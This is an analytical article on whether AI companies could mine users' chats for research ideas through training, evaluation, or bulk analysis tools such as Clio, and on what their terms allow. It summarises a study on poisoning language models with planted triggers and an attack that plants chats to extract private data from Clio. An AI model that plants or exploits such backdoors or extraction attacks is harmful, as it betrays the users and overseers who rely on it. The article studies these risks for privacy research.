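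This does not prove that 250 pages of somebody's mathematics will change a model's output about fluid dynamics. The poisoned documents all contained one simple link, between a phrase and gibberish, and nothing else in the corpus contradicted it. An idea for a proof is far more complicated, and the paper leaves open whether complicated behaviours need more examples. In another experiment, a model learned to switch from English to German at a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually removed the behaviour. The researchers did not test whether the planted behaviours would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Their largest corpus was also about 77 times smaller than the one in the example.

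The share is a poor guide for other reasons too. It compares the drafts with text on every subject. If the corpus has only 20 million tokens about blow-up in fluids, the drafts are a tenth of the training text on that topic. The drafts may also never enter the corpus, because labs gather 10 to 20 times more data than they use, according to the RLHF Book. Or a company may use them at a later training stage, where the datasets are much smaller. Forty sessions in a fine-tuning set the size of OLMo's would be about one example in 23,000.

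Even a weak influence might matter when a company runs a model thousands of times. Suppose a model would normally try a particular construction once in 10,000 attempts, and the drafts raise this to once in 1,000. Someone chatting with the model would never notice the difference. But if 10,000 agents worked separately, roughly the size of the group that solved Navier–Stokes, about ten would try the construction instead of one. The company could respond that even without the drafts, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one agent tried it.

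### Testing a new model on old conversations

In its pure form, evaluation takes only scores from conversations, such as the rates of misbehaviour OpenAI measured by replaying old chats. But a score doesn't show how to fix a fault, so somebody usually has to read examples, and OpenAI's system for finding its chatbot's mistakes quotes conversations as evidence. If the new model bluffed its way through the second step of the lemma, for instance, staff would see the lemma as part of that evidence. They would be looking for the bluff, but a mathematician among them might also take an interest in the lemma.

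Test data can also become training data, sometimes without anyone copying a file. The most obvious way is to reuse the tasks. According to a talk published by AI Engineer (2025), the same package of software, tasks and rewards can be used to evaluate a model, produce examples for fine-tuning and run reinforcement learning. In the talk's account, the tasks may come from a live stream of users' requests. A company that has built such a package for testing can train on it with little extra work.

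A team may also find a mistake during a test and write new training examples that resemble the conversation where it appeared. The examples might reuse the mathematics from that conversation or only the type of mistake.

Choosing between models leaks the least information from users' conversations. If a company tests eight versions of a model on those conversations and releases the best one, the test has influenced the product. But a choice among eight carries at most three bits of information, or three yes-or-no answers, which is far too little to convey a lemma.

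Developers have their own reason to keep test data out of training, since a model trained on the test will score higher than its ability warrants. The user's settings may not keep the two separate, because the permission that let OpenAI use conversations in its replay also covers training.

### Could anyone detect the influence?

A user can plant a marker in her chats to test later whether the company trained on them. The mathematician makes up a million names for her lemma, picks one at random and uses it only in her chats. When a new model comes out, she compares how likely it is to produce each name. If the name she picked ranks first, which would happen by luck only one time in a million, the company almost certainly trained on her chats or on something made from them.

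If her name doesn't stand out, she learns much less, because distillation and reinforcement learning could both drop the name and keep the lemma. The model may also not learn a name that appears in only a few chats, since 100 documents were too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Even if her name does stand out, that would show only that her text entered training, not that her lemma helped the model prove anything.

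A marker in the mathematics itself would survive rewording better. Mapmakers used to draw streets that didn't exist to catch people who copied their maps. A mathematician could take an unnecessary detour in her proof, or choose a strange constant where any large number would do. Real drafts are full of accidental quirks like these, and Buckmaster could still look for his own in the proof that OpenAI published. A match would be strong evidence that the idea had passed from his draft to that proof, but it wouldn't show how. There would be no match if a model had removed the quirks while tidying up the argument.

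Membership inference means trying to work out whether a particular text was in the training data, without using a marker. The usual approach is to check whether the model predicts the text suspiciously well compared with similar texts it cannot have been trained on. According to Wiener's notes on *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, large models are vulnerable to this, although people once thought they were safe because they train on most texts only once.

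The comparison is hard to interpret for a proof. A strong model may assign a high probability to a correct argument because it is correct, or because a published paper contains something similar. But if the company trained on a paraphrase, the model may assign a low probability to the original draft. Outsiders would also need access to the model's probabilities, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model was not public when the dispute began.

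All these tests have to distinguish memorisation from good guessing. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) studies bots that turn a customer's requests into a short record, for example an expensive Chinese restaurant in the north of town. A bot counts as having memorised a record if it can complete the record from its first part without seeing the conversation. But a town has only a few districts, so a bot that answers "north" may have guessed correctly by chance.

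Pappu and colleagues account for lucky guesses by adding a second model as a control. Ideally, the control trains on the same data as the first model, minus the example being tested. If only the first model can complete the example, then training on it made the difference. This is the clearest form of data attribution, or tracing a model's output back to the training data behind it. But training a separate control for every example is extremely expensive, so Pappu and colleagues used a single control that had seen none of the examples they were testing.

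Their test detects near-copies, but the same design would work for an idea that someone has reworded. A company could give both models the open problem a thousand times and count how often each one tries the disputed approach. If the model that had seen the drafts tried it 50 times and the other tried it 5 times, the drafts would be the likely cause. The company would have to repeat the training a few times, because two runs can differ by chance, but it might not have to start from scratch each time. For some of their experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained model, and a company could do the same with a copy it saved before the drafts went in. That would still cost a lot, though perhaps not out of proportion to what OpenAI spent on the Millennium problems.

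An easier first step is to search the training data for the idea. The embeddings that Barbero and colleagues used can find passages with a similar meaning even when the wording differs. They also work without the user's name, so de-identification would do little to hinder a search of OpenAI's data for Buckmaster's construction. A match would show that the model could have learned the idea from a user. Finding no match would be reassuring about the data searched, but embeddings can miss a short remark in a long chat.

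Dates can settle some cases. If a company stopped collecting training data before a user typed in an idea, the model cannot have learned it from that user, even in reworded form. Dates can rule out influence more conclusively than any of the other tests, which may be why OpenAI could be categorical about Buckmaster's most recent prompts.

A cutoff date can rule out a user's data only if it covers every stage of training and every model that wrote or graded the training material. The date training began is not enough, because OpenAI began training its new model 13 days after Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof, so the proof could have been in the data. By OpenAI's account, training also continued while the agents were working, and the company moved them to a newer version of the model partway through. OpenAI has not published the relevant cutoff, which is the last day on which any user's data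 could have entered that final version.

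## Can a company find research ideas by analysing chats in bulk?

A company can analyse yesterday's transcripts in bulk without training a model on them, so a training cutoff doesn't protect users from this. The systems that companies have described would probably miss the mathematician's lemma, but companies could adapt much of the same software to look for ideas like hers.

### How Clio works

Anthropic's Clio is the best documented of these systems. Suppose the mathematician's chat is in its sample. A small, cheap Claude model reads the chat and answers a set question about it, such as what the user is asking for overall, in at most two sentences and without proper nouns. For the lemma, it might write that the user wanted to check a step in a number theory proof.

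Clio then turns each summary into an embedding and groups summaries with similar meanings into clusters, often thousands of them. It drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from just outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description. A model then removes any cluster whose description still contains private details. Analysts can browse the rest, from broad headings such as academic research to narrow ones such as cancer immunology.

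Tamkin and colleagues, who built Clio, do not give the minimum cluster sizes. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example. With a minimum like that, Clio would drop a cluster about the lemma alone. More likely, it would put the mathematician's chat in a large cluster about checking proofs, and the cluster's description would include nothing specific to that chat.

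To measure accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also read 100 randomly chosen real chats and found 93% of the summaries accurate. The main weakness was that summaries of long chats on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. Clio is therefore most likely to summarise a chat badly when it is something like a long research session with a lemma in the middle.

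In a test on 5,000 real chats, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. A model made these judgments, and in a separate test on 1,237 examples it was right 98% of the time.

These results give little evidence about whether an idea is safe, because "private" here means information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. An unpublished lemma with no names attached would probably score 5, the safest mark on the 1-to-5 scale.

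### What bulk analysis has found

Anthropic built Clio partly to catch misuse that isn't visible in a single chat. In one case, it found a large cluster of chats from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single chat broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinated, and removed them. Staff also used Clio to find people reselling access to Claude.

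Bulk analysis has also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's safety software, which had flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their monsters could do, but often missed translations of sexually explicit text. OpenAI's similar searches have found faults in the chatbot, such as spreadsheet code that deleted a user's data. A company that analysed no chats would lose these benefits.

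Anthropic already has a version of Clio that can pick out individuals. When it uses Clio for safety work, it switches off some of the protections. It keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check and can trace results back to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff may see those results. This makes sense for catching spammers, since a cluster from someone with five accounts could otherwise be too small to keep.

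Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outsiders. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams wrote their own questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams saw only the resulting categories and percentages. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo.

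Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists the harms that the published results must not cause, such as letting an outsider find "a recognizable company's unannounced product plans". Anthropic therefore accepts that a summary of many chats can give away an idea. But the list covers only what outsiders could learn from published data, and explicitly excludes Anthropic's own use of the system. Anthropic says on a help page that employees who use Clio to study usage patterns get no access to raw conversations through it, and that each finding must reflect a diverse set of users.

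### OpenAI's study of 1,819 scientists

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a bulk analysis specifically about scientists. It covers more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 people in seven fields, including mathematics and biology. All were enrolled in ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which gives academics free access. They had joined during a summer pilot, and their messages came from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a report on the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The researchers also surveyed 251 of the participants.

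Over half of the average scientist's messages were about reading or writing, but 68% of the scientists had also sent at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas. In about 36% of the messages about ideas, the scientist asked for help improving an idea they already had. In another 35%, they gave ChatGPT a specific question to work on. They asked it to propose a research question in only 23%.

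So in roughly seven out of ten of these messages, the scientist brought the idea or the question, and those are the messages that anyone mining for ideas would want. Liao and colleagues also found that scientists asked for a clarification, a check or a revision after about a third of their requests. A stored project may therefore contain successive versions of the same idea, along with the scientist's objections to each.

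Some of the ideas may belong to people who never joined the programme. Drawing on *Nature*'s coverage, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the scientists had used AI to assess manuscripts. If they pasted in manuscripts they were reviewing for a journal, OpenAI now stores unpublished work whose authors had no say in whether it was shared.

Software sorted the messages by research activity, and the research team saw only the labels, not the messages or ChatGPT's answers. This protected the scientists, but critics of the study pointed out that it also kept anyone from checking the labels. They added that the participants were already interested in AI, so the 68% may not apply to scientists in general.

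Nobody could recover a lemma from a table of such labels, but to produce the table, OpenAI's software had to find the messages in which each scientist was developing ideas. If OpenAI kept the labels attached to the messages, a later search could use them to find those messages again. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI has run such a search.

### "Not trained on" and "not analysed"

OpenAI announced the programme in July in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, promising "business-grade privacy and security protections" and saying it would not train on participants' data by default. The announcement doesn't mention research on their messages, but it includes charts of what scientists had asked ChatGPT and Codex to do over the previous month, so OpenAI was already doing this kind of analysis.

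OpenAI is much clearer on the programme's help page. It writes that it may use application data, and anything participants share through their accounts, to study how people use ChatGPT, and that it may combine this with public data. It says it will publish the findings only in aggregate, de-identified form, and that by default it won't train on any of the data.

It is less clear whether the summer participants had agreed to this. OpenAI updated the page in late November, after the study came out, and the page says that earlier awards keep their own terms. Those terms may have contained the same clause, or OpenAI may have relied on its general privacy policy, which lets it use personal data for research.

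Either way, OpenAI could keep its promise not to train on these messages and still run software over more than half a million of them. Promising not to train on messages is different from promising not to analyse them, and in the announcement OpenAI promised the scientists only the first. A scientist who read "not used to train our models" and assumed that nothing would analyse her messages would have been wrong.

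In Anthropic's pilot, the study of coding sessions used data only from consumers who had allowed the company to use it to improve its models. The pilot's appendix mentions no such condition for the ordinary Claude chats that the Stanford and Oxford teams studied. Whether users can refuse this kind of analysis depends on what they agreed to when they signed up.

### What mining for ideas would require

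To search for ideas with a system like Clio, a company would start by changing the question it asks about each chat. One of Anthropic's examples is "What type of guidance is this person asking for?" The company could instead ask what the user has proved or discovered that isn't in the literature. It could also narrow the sample first, for example to chats that contain an original mathematical argument. Anthropic used a similar filter before the 2024 US elections, when it had Claude judge whether each chat was related to American politics and analysed only those that were.

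To find research ideas this way, a company would need much finer categories and would have to remove the minimum cluster sizes, because a new idea may appear in only one person's chats. It would also need a link to the account if it wanted to identify the user or read the rest of the project. Anthropic's safety runs already keep small clusters and can trace accounts, so the main obstacles to those two changes are the rules about who may use those settings and for what.

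Ranking the results is harder. Clio can score chats from 1 to 5 for how worrying they are, and its scores correlate well with human judgements (0.84). Judging whether a lemma is new takes far more work, since the model would have to check the proof and search the literature. If the user worked in Lean, which checks proofs automatically, the model could skip the first step. The company could instead rank people. OpenAI already has a list of experts, because applicants to its academic programme have to show that they have recently published research in their field.

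Such a search would produce many false leads. Anthropic warns outside researchers that if they ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. If a company asked Claude to find discoveries, it would probably label some students' homework as discoveries. Anthropic's staff spend weeks rewording their questions to avoid this sort of error. A company mining for ideas could correct such errors more easily by reading the promising chats.

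Cost would not be much of an obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each with Clio cost $48.81. Even if each of the 8.4 million weekly messages on advanced science and mathematics were a separate conversation, a first pass at that price would cost about $4,100 a week. Research chats are often longer, which would raise the cost. A strong model that checked the proofs would cost far more per chat, but it would only have to read chats that got through the first pass.

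All of this describes what a company could do, but no company is known to have built or run a search of users' chats for research ideas. Neither Clio nor OpenAI's study was such a search.

A company could learn something useful with much smaller changes if it looked for research activity instead of ideas. Clio can already colour its clusters by how fast they are growing. OpenAI's January 2026 report on scientific use, covered in Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), shows frequent use of ChatGPT in computational chemistry and particle physics. Those categories are far too broad to reveal anyone's project. But if a finer analysis showed that chats about blow-up in fluids had tripled since June, and that the users had moved from asking for background reading to checking proofs in Lean, that would suggest a solution was close, much as the rumour did in September.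 The analysis could show this without revealing anyone's mathematics.

### Why specialists stand out

Tom Howarth raised this possibility in *Science* on October 20, 2026, in a report on whether a chatbot could tip off a scientific rival. According to Research POP's summary of the report, *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), chats taken together could show which problems are attracting attention, where researchers are stuck and which approaches look close to a breakthrough. Howarth presents this as a possible way to find research ideas, not as evidence about how OpenAI or Anthropic got their results.

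Another question in the report is whether privacy protections designed for large populations work for small research communities. Millions of people ask chatbots about their CVs, so a cluster about CVs exposes nobody. But suppose only 12 people in the world work on a certain problem, and each has ten chats about it in the sample. Those 120 chats pass a minimum of 50 conversations, so only the minimum number of accounts could keep the cluster hidden. If that minimum is ten, the 12 accounts pass it too and the cluster appears. It contains no names, but anyone in the field could list the 12 people from memory.

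Counting accounts also overstates the number of independent people. When OpenAI launched its academic programme, each researcher could invite up to four collaborators, so a single project could have five accounts. A minimum of five accounts would not protect such a project.

Specialists' vocabulary may also identify them. Before Anthropic published the results of its pilot, it asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to spend two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated phrases peculiar to that software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially and make descriptions less likely to copy distinctive wording. The second change matters for groups like Mestre's, which called its enzymes "jumbotrons". If that word appeared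 in a cluster description, the few people who had heard it would know whose work it was.

### Can outsiders get information out of these systems?

A rival at another institution might also try to learn from the published results. Annamalai and colleagues tested an attack in which an outsider who already knows a few facts about someone plants chats that make the system describe that person's conversation. They ran it on their own copy of Clio, with invented medical chats mixed into real public ones. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and what they extracted was almost never wrong. The model meant to catch private details missed major leaks.

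Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because the attacker wouldn't know a study's timing or questions in advance, and the planted chats would have to be randomly selected from an enormous number of others. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances might know the timing and questions, and that some malicious users already send huge numbers of chats. They also found that fewer chats were vulnerable when the system analysed more of them, which supports Anthropic's view for the very largest studies.

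The experiment is only a rough guide to the risk for research. The attackers had to pick the right disease from a list, whereas nobody has a list of possible lemmas. But a rival would already know a lot about who works on a problem and what terms they use. The rival could confirm a suspicion, for example that a certain group had switched to a new method, more easily than extract a proof.

### Differential privacy for two collaborators

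Annamalai and colleagues think that more filters of the same kind won't be enough, and that these systems need a formal privacy guarantee. They name URANIA as a system that has one. The standard guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any one user's data can affect the results. Tamkin and colleagues considered it for Clio but found it hard to apply to a system that writes descriptions in ordinary language.

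The definition compares two sets of transcripts, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes a certain user's data and the other doesn't. The analysis, M, has some randomness in it, for instance because it adds a small random number to every count. It is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

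Adding or removing one user can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.7. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that user from the results.

Suppose ε is 1 for each user, and two collaborators are working on the same unpublished idea. Suppose also that if neither had used the chatbot, there would still be a 5% chance that the results mentioned their problem, because of the random numbers. Adding the first collaborator's chats can multiply that chance by at most e, to 13.6%. Adding the second's can multiply it by at most e again, so the bound for the pair is e squared, or about 7.4, and the chance could be as high as 37%.

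For a group of five, the bound is e^5, or about 148, and the guarantee would allow the chance to rise from 5% to more than 99%. These are upper limits, and the real effect may be much smaller. But a research group that shares an idea gets a weaker guarantee than each member does individually, and the people with the most to lose from being scooped often work in groups.

A company could compensate by choosing a smaller ε. With an ε of 0.2 per user, the bound for a group of five is e again. The usual method would then add about five times as much noise, typically around seven accounts in either direction instead of one or two. An error of seven makes no difference to a cluster of 10,000 people, but makes it hard to tell whether a cluster of five exists.

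The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether ε applies to each conversation or each user. If ε is 1 per conversation, a mathematician with 40 sessions on one project has a bound of e^40, which is no protection in practice. Privacy loss also accumulates across studies, so four weekly reports with an ε of 1 each can have a total ε of 4 for someone whose chats are in all of them.

Differential privacy limits what rivals, outside researchers and the company's own analysts can learn from the results. But the company still has the original transcripts and can analyse them again without adding noise. To prevent that, the mathematician has to rely on the company's internal rules and the terms of her account.

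## What do users agree to?

The mathematician's consumer account protects her lemma less than a business account would. Consumer terms let the company use her chats for broad purposes, and it is unclear whether those include looking for her ideas. Business terms, at least at OpenAI, limit the company's use of chats much more.

### The wording for consumer accounts

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, the company may use what a user types and the answers she gets to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve our Services". "Services" means ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products for individuals. A theorem about prime numbers isn't a service, and publishing one doesn't obviously improve ChatGPT. OpenAI could argue that trying to prove a user's lemma is good practice for its models, but that would only justify using the lemma as an exercise, not publishing the result.

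The clause applies much more clearly to some other people's ideas. If the machine-learning researcher types in a new training method, the clause allows OpenAI to use it to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI could also use a founder's plan for a tutoring app to develop its own service. People whose ideas an AI company could put into its own products therefore have the least protection.

OpenAI's privacy policy is broader and lets the company use personal data to "conduct research". Its only example is developing new features, which suggests product research, but it does not define "research", and OpenAI now does research in mathematics too. According to ConductAtlas, the US version that took effect on September 10, 2026, two days after OpenAI's statement on Navier–Stokes, still permits research. However, the privacy policy is not part of the contract users accept, so it is doubtful that they have agreed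 to "research" in the way they agreed to the terms.

Consumers' best protection is a rule on an OpenAI help page that staff and contractors may open users' content "only as needed" for four stated reasons. Looking for research ideas isn't one of them, so an employee who searched chats for lemmas would be breaking the rule. But the rule covers only people, not software. OpenAI can also edit the help page at any time, whereas it must give 30 days' notice before changing its terms in a way that materially harms users.

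Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* has almost the same phrase as OpenAI's, "To improve the Services and conduct research". Anthropic used the phrase before it began training on consumer chats. An earlier version of the policy listed it just before a general promise not to train on users' inputs and outputs, so "research" had to mean something other than training. Users who relied on that promise were still allowing research.

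Google's right to use Gemini data to develop new services would cover the founder's plan even more easily than OpenAI's wording does. All three companies' wording is too vague to determine whether they may take the lemma. A company that took it would have to interpret "research" very broadly, but it would not be breaking an explicit promise in its consumer terms.

### What a business account adds

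Under its business agreement, OpenAI "will only use Customer Content as necessary" to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Its consumer terms lack the word "only." The business agreement also bars OpenAI from using that content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. The wording comes from the May 2025 version, and ConductAtlas's current entry for the agreement has the same clause.

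The 2025 version also treats everything a customer types in, and every answer, as confidential information. OpenAI may use this information only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under the agreement. Together, these clauses rule out searching customers' chats for ideas. OpenAI would breach both if it took the lemma from a business account and published it.

The customer would still have to show that this had happened. The duty of confidentiality doesn't cover anything OpenAI already knew, received lawfully from someone else, or "independently developed without use of" the customer's information. A dispute would therefore depend on much the same evidence as the Navier–Stokes case, such as access logs, prompts and training data.

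When the contract ends, OpenAI has to delete the customer's content within 30 days, but the confidentiality clause is not on the list of clauses that continue to apply. An employee who had read the lemma could still remember it after the deletion.

A business account also gives the researcher's organisation more power over her chats. The organisation can choose to share API data (data from software that connects directly to the models), which OpenAI uses to "identify usage patterns" and to inform training. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, administrators of an Enterprise account may be able to read, share and remove members' content. A researcher who competes with the head of her department might therefore be safer with a consumer account.

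Companies can offer strict terms to smaller customers too. In its *Education terms*, which apply to teachers, OpenAI writes that it "will not use your Content to develop or improve the Services". It could make the same promise to every scientist with a personal account.

Business customers also have more control over storage. OpenAI keeps their ChatGPT conversations until users delete them, but the owner of an Enterprise account can set a limit of 90 days or more. OpenAI deletes API data after 30 days, according to ConductAtlas. Qualifying API customers can choose to have OpenAI store nothing, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

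The table compares OpenAI's two kinds of account with Anthropic's consumer account.

| | OpenAI consumer | OpenAI business | Anthropic consumer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training by default | Yes | No | Yes, unless the user declines |
| Training opt-out | Yes, with exceptions | Not needed; the customer can opt in | Yes, with exceptions |
| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Until deletion in ChatGPT, or a limit the Enterprise owner sets; 30 days for the API | From 30 days after deletion to five years |
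| Human review | Abuse, support, legal matters and, without an opt-out, model performance | A narrow group of staff, for specific reasons | Safety enforcement, feedback, and training work on chats the user allows |
| Analysis and research | "conduct research" | Only as necessary for the service, the law, policy enforcement or preventing abuse, unless the customer agrees to more | "conduct research" |
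| Product development | "develop, and improve our Services" | Only if the customer agrees | "improve the Services" |
| Ownership | The user keeps her inputs and owns the outputs | The customer keeps its inputs and owns the outputs | The user keeps her inputs, and owns the outputs if she follows the terms |
| Mining for ideas | No explicit rule; the wording fits ideas for AI products best | The agreement rules it out | No explicit rule |

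OpenAI gets much wider rights over a shared GPT than over an ordinary chat. A GPT is a custom version of ChatGPT that a user builds with their own instructions and files. Anyone who shares one gives OpenAI an "irrevocable, royalty-free license" to use, modify and distribute all of it, including the uploaded files. OpenAI probably wrote this clause for GPTs offered to the public, but it applies to "sharing your GPT with others" and has no exception for a GPT shared with one colleague.

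If the mathematician puts her draft into a GPT so that her co-author can ask it questions, she may be giving OpenAI permission to use the draft for its own purposes. A business account might not prevent this, because the service terms override the business agreement where the two conflict.

### What a training opt-out leaves out

OpenAI's training opt-out is a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. OpenAI says turning it off applies only to new conversations, so it does little for someone already months into a project, as Thom was when he switched training off in June. He would be wise to start a new chat after changing the setting instead of continuing an old one.

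Codex has a separate setting, "Include environments", which controls whether OpenAI can train on additional context from the user's working environment. Turning off training in ChatGPT doesn't change it, so a mathematician who keeps her drafts in a Codex project, as Buckmaster did, has to check both. Voice mode also has its own control, and if someone uses ChatGPT without signing in, their choice applies only to that browser.

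Giving a thumbs up or down can override a user's opt-out from training, and so can using Daybreak, one of OpenAI's programmes for more sensitive work such as cybersecurity. OpenAI may train on Daybreak sessions from personal accounts even if the user has opted out, and says this helps it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. That purpose is reasonable, but people who look for security flaws have unusually good reasons to keep their findings private until the flaws are fixed.

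Anthropic makes similar exceptions. In a summary of its 2026 policy changes, Anthropic told users that they can control whether it uses their conversations to improve its models. But ConductAtlas notes that this control doesn't cover conversations that are flagged for safety or explicitly reported. This exception matters much more in virology than in number theory, because chats about virology are more likely to be flagged.

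When Anthropic uses a chat for training, it may use the entire conversation. It leaves out the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies that content into the chat. A draft that stays in the mathematician's Drive is therefore safer than one she pastes in, but Anthropic may still train on Claude's answers about it. Anthropic doesn't train on incognito chats, even if the user has allowed training.

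All these settings concern training. If a user turns training off, OpenAI can still scan their chats for abuse, open them for support or legal reasons, and analyse them in bulk.

OpenAI's opt-out also limits what the company keeps after a user deletes a chat. OpenAI may keep de-identified copies, but only of chats the user had allowed it to use for improving its models. If the mathematician opts out before she types in the lemma and later deletes the chat, OpenAI should keep nothing except what it needs for security or legal reasons. If she opts out afterwards, a copy may already exist that she can't delete.

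### Can users refuse analysis?

After the 2026 disputes, some users complained online that they could turn off training but not analysis. That is true of the settings OpenAI describes for consumer accounts, which cover training, memory, advertising and stored chats. None of them stops OpenAI from analysing how people use ChatGPT.

In Europe, users can object to some uses of their data. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated on August 24, 2026, treats analysis "to understand how our Services are used" as part of providing the service under OpenAI's contract with the user. For improving its services and conducting research, OpenAI relies on a different legal ground, "legitimate interests", meaning its own good reasons for using the data. Users have a right to object to uses based on legitimate interests, but the policy mentions no such right for analysis done under the contract.

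Someone in Germany, such as Thom, could therefore object to OpenAI using his chats for research, but probably not to OpenAI counting how many people use ChatGPT for mathematics. A search for unpublished proofs would be hard to describe as a usage count, so he should be able to object to it. An objection may come too late for chats that OpenAI has already de-identified, because OpenAI may no longer be able to tell which are his. OpenAI's US policy doesn't list a right to object, but it says users may have a right to restrict how OpenAI handles their data, depending on where they live.

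Users elsewhere can still reduce how much chat data is available to analyse. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, and OpenAI doesn't train on them. It may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and it doesn't promise to leave them out of bulk analysis during that time. The mathematician could also delete her chats, or move to a business account if her university has one.

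The complaint is mostly right about the settings but too strong as a general claim. A consumer in the United States can largely avoid having her chats analyzed, but only by giving up something else, such as the saved chat history she may need for a long project.

Anthropic protects users mainly by limiting what its analysts can see. Its *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* promises that Anthropic will extract "only general patterns and trends" when it uses Clio for research. Searching chats for research ideas would break that promise, because a new lemma in one person's chat is not a general pattern. But the promise is about Clio and doesn't obviously extend to other software Anthropic might use.

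### Ownership and competition

OpenAI's users keep their rights in what they type and own the answers they receive. Anthropic offers much the same, provided the user complies with its terms. These clauses only settle who owns the text of a conversation. Whether anyone can own an idea in it, such as a lemma, is a separate legal question.

OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar answers, which its promise of ownership doesn't cover. If ChatGPT later suggests the lemma to someone else, the terms give the mathematician no claim to that answer. They also give her no rights in a proof that OpenAI's own agents write.

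She also promises OpenAI that she has the rights and permissions needed for whatever she types in. If she pastes in someone else's work without permission, such as a co-author's draft or a manuscript she is reviewing for a journal, she may be the one in breach. Her co-author never accepted OpenAI's terms but may still lose control of the idea.

OpenAI's terms prohibit users from using ChatGPT's answers to develop models that compete with OpenAI. A narrow exception lets business customers fine-tune OpenAI's own models and build tools for sorting or classifying data, as long as they keep those tools in-house. Neither the consumer terms nor the business agreement stops OpenAI from competing with its customers.

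This matters most for the machine-learning researcher. If she develops her training method with ChatGPT's help and uses the answers to build a rival model, she breaks the terms, but OpenAI may use the same conversation to develop ChatGPT. Opting out of training might not stop OpenAI from adopting her method, because that is different from training on her chat. Under the help page's rule, opting out would stop staff from opening the chat to improve the models, but the rule doesn't cover access by software.

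OpenAI could promise not to use a customer's content to compete with that customer. Its business agreement already comes close to this, and OpenAI would still be free to work on the same problem independently. A promise never to compete with its users would be impractical, because more than a billion of them work on nearly everything and OpenAI would have to give up most research.

OpenAI's terms don't give the company a share in its users' discoveries, or users a share in the company's. OpenAI assigns any rights it has in ChatGPT's answers to the user, so if ChatGPT helps a biologist find a drug, the terms don't entitle OpenAI to part of the proceeds. The terms mention compensation for users only in connection with feedback, which OpenAI may use "without restriction or compensation". Under its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI may use feedback only to provide, maintain, develop and improve its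 services.

Feedback could reveal more than a user realises. If the mathematician marks an answer as wrong and writes that the second step fails because of her lemma, she has arguably included the lemma in her feedback. The US consumer terms don't define feedback, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could use the lemma without restriction. She would be safer writing only that the step is wrong.

If OpenAI did take an idea, the US consumer terms would leave the user with little compensation. They limit OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, which is $240 for someone paying $20 a month. They also exclude lost profits and goodwill, which would be most of a founder's loss if a larger company launched her product first. The European terms are more favorable to ordinary consumers, but they set a similar limit for anyone who uses ChatGPT for business.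 The law may override some of these limits.

Users can still ask a court to stop the misuse of their intellectual property. A court order might help the founder, because it could stop the rival from continuing to sell the product. It would help the mathematician much less, because it couldn't make her the first to publish a theorem that is already public.

OpenAI's 2025 business agreement normally caps liability at a year's payments, but the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The customer can also claim lost profits for a breach of confidentiality. Deliberately searching a business customer's chats for research ideas could therefore cost OpenAI far more than searching a consumer's.

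### How well do users understand this?

Many users probably don't know what they have agreed to, partly because of how companies present the choice. When Anthropic began asking for permission to train on chats in 2025, its pop-up had a large "Accept" button and a much less prominent setting for training, as Field reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. Users who didn't opt out also agreed to the five-year storage period, so a user in a hurry could easily accept both training and storage without noticing.

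To find out what could happen to her lemma, the mathematician would need to read OpenAI's terms of use, its privacy policy, and separate help pages on data controls, training and staff access. If she has shared a GPT, she would also need to read the service terms. The help pages change often, so what she read when she signed up may no longer apply.

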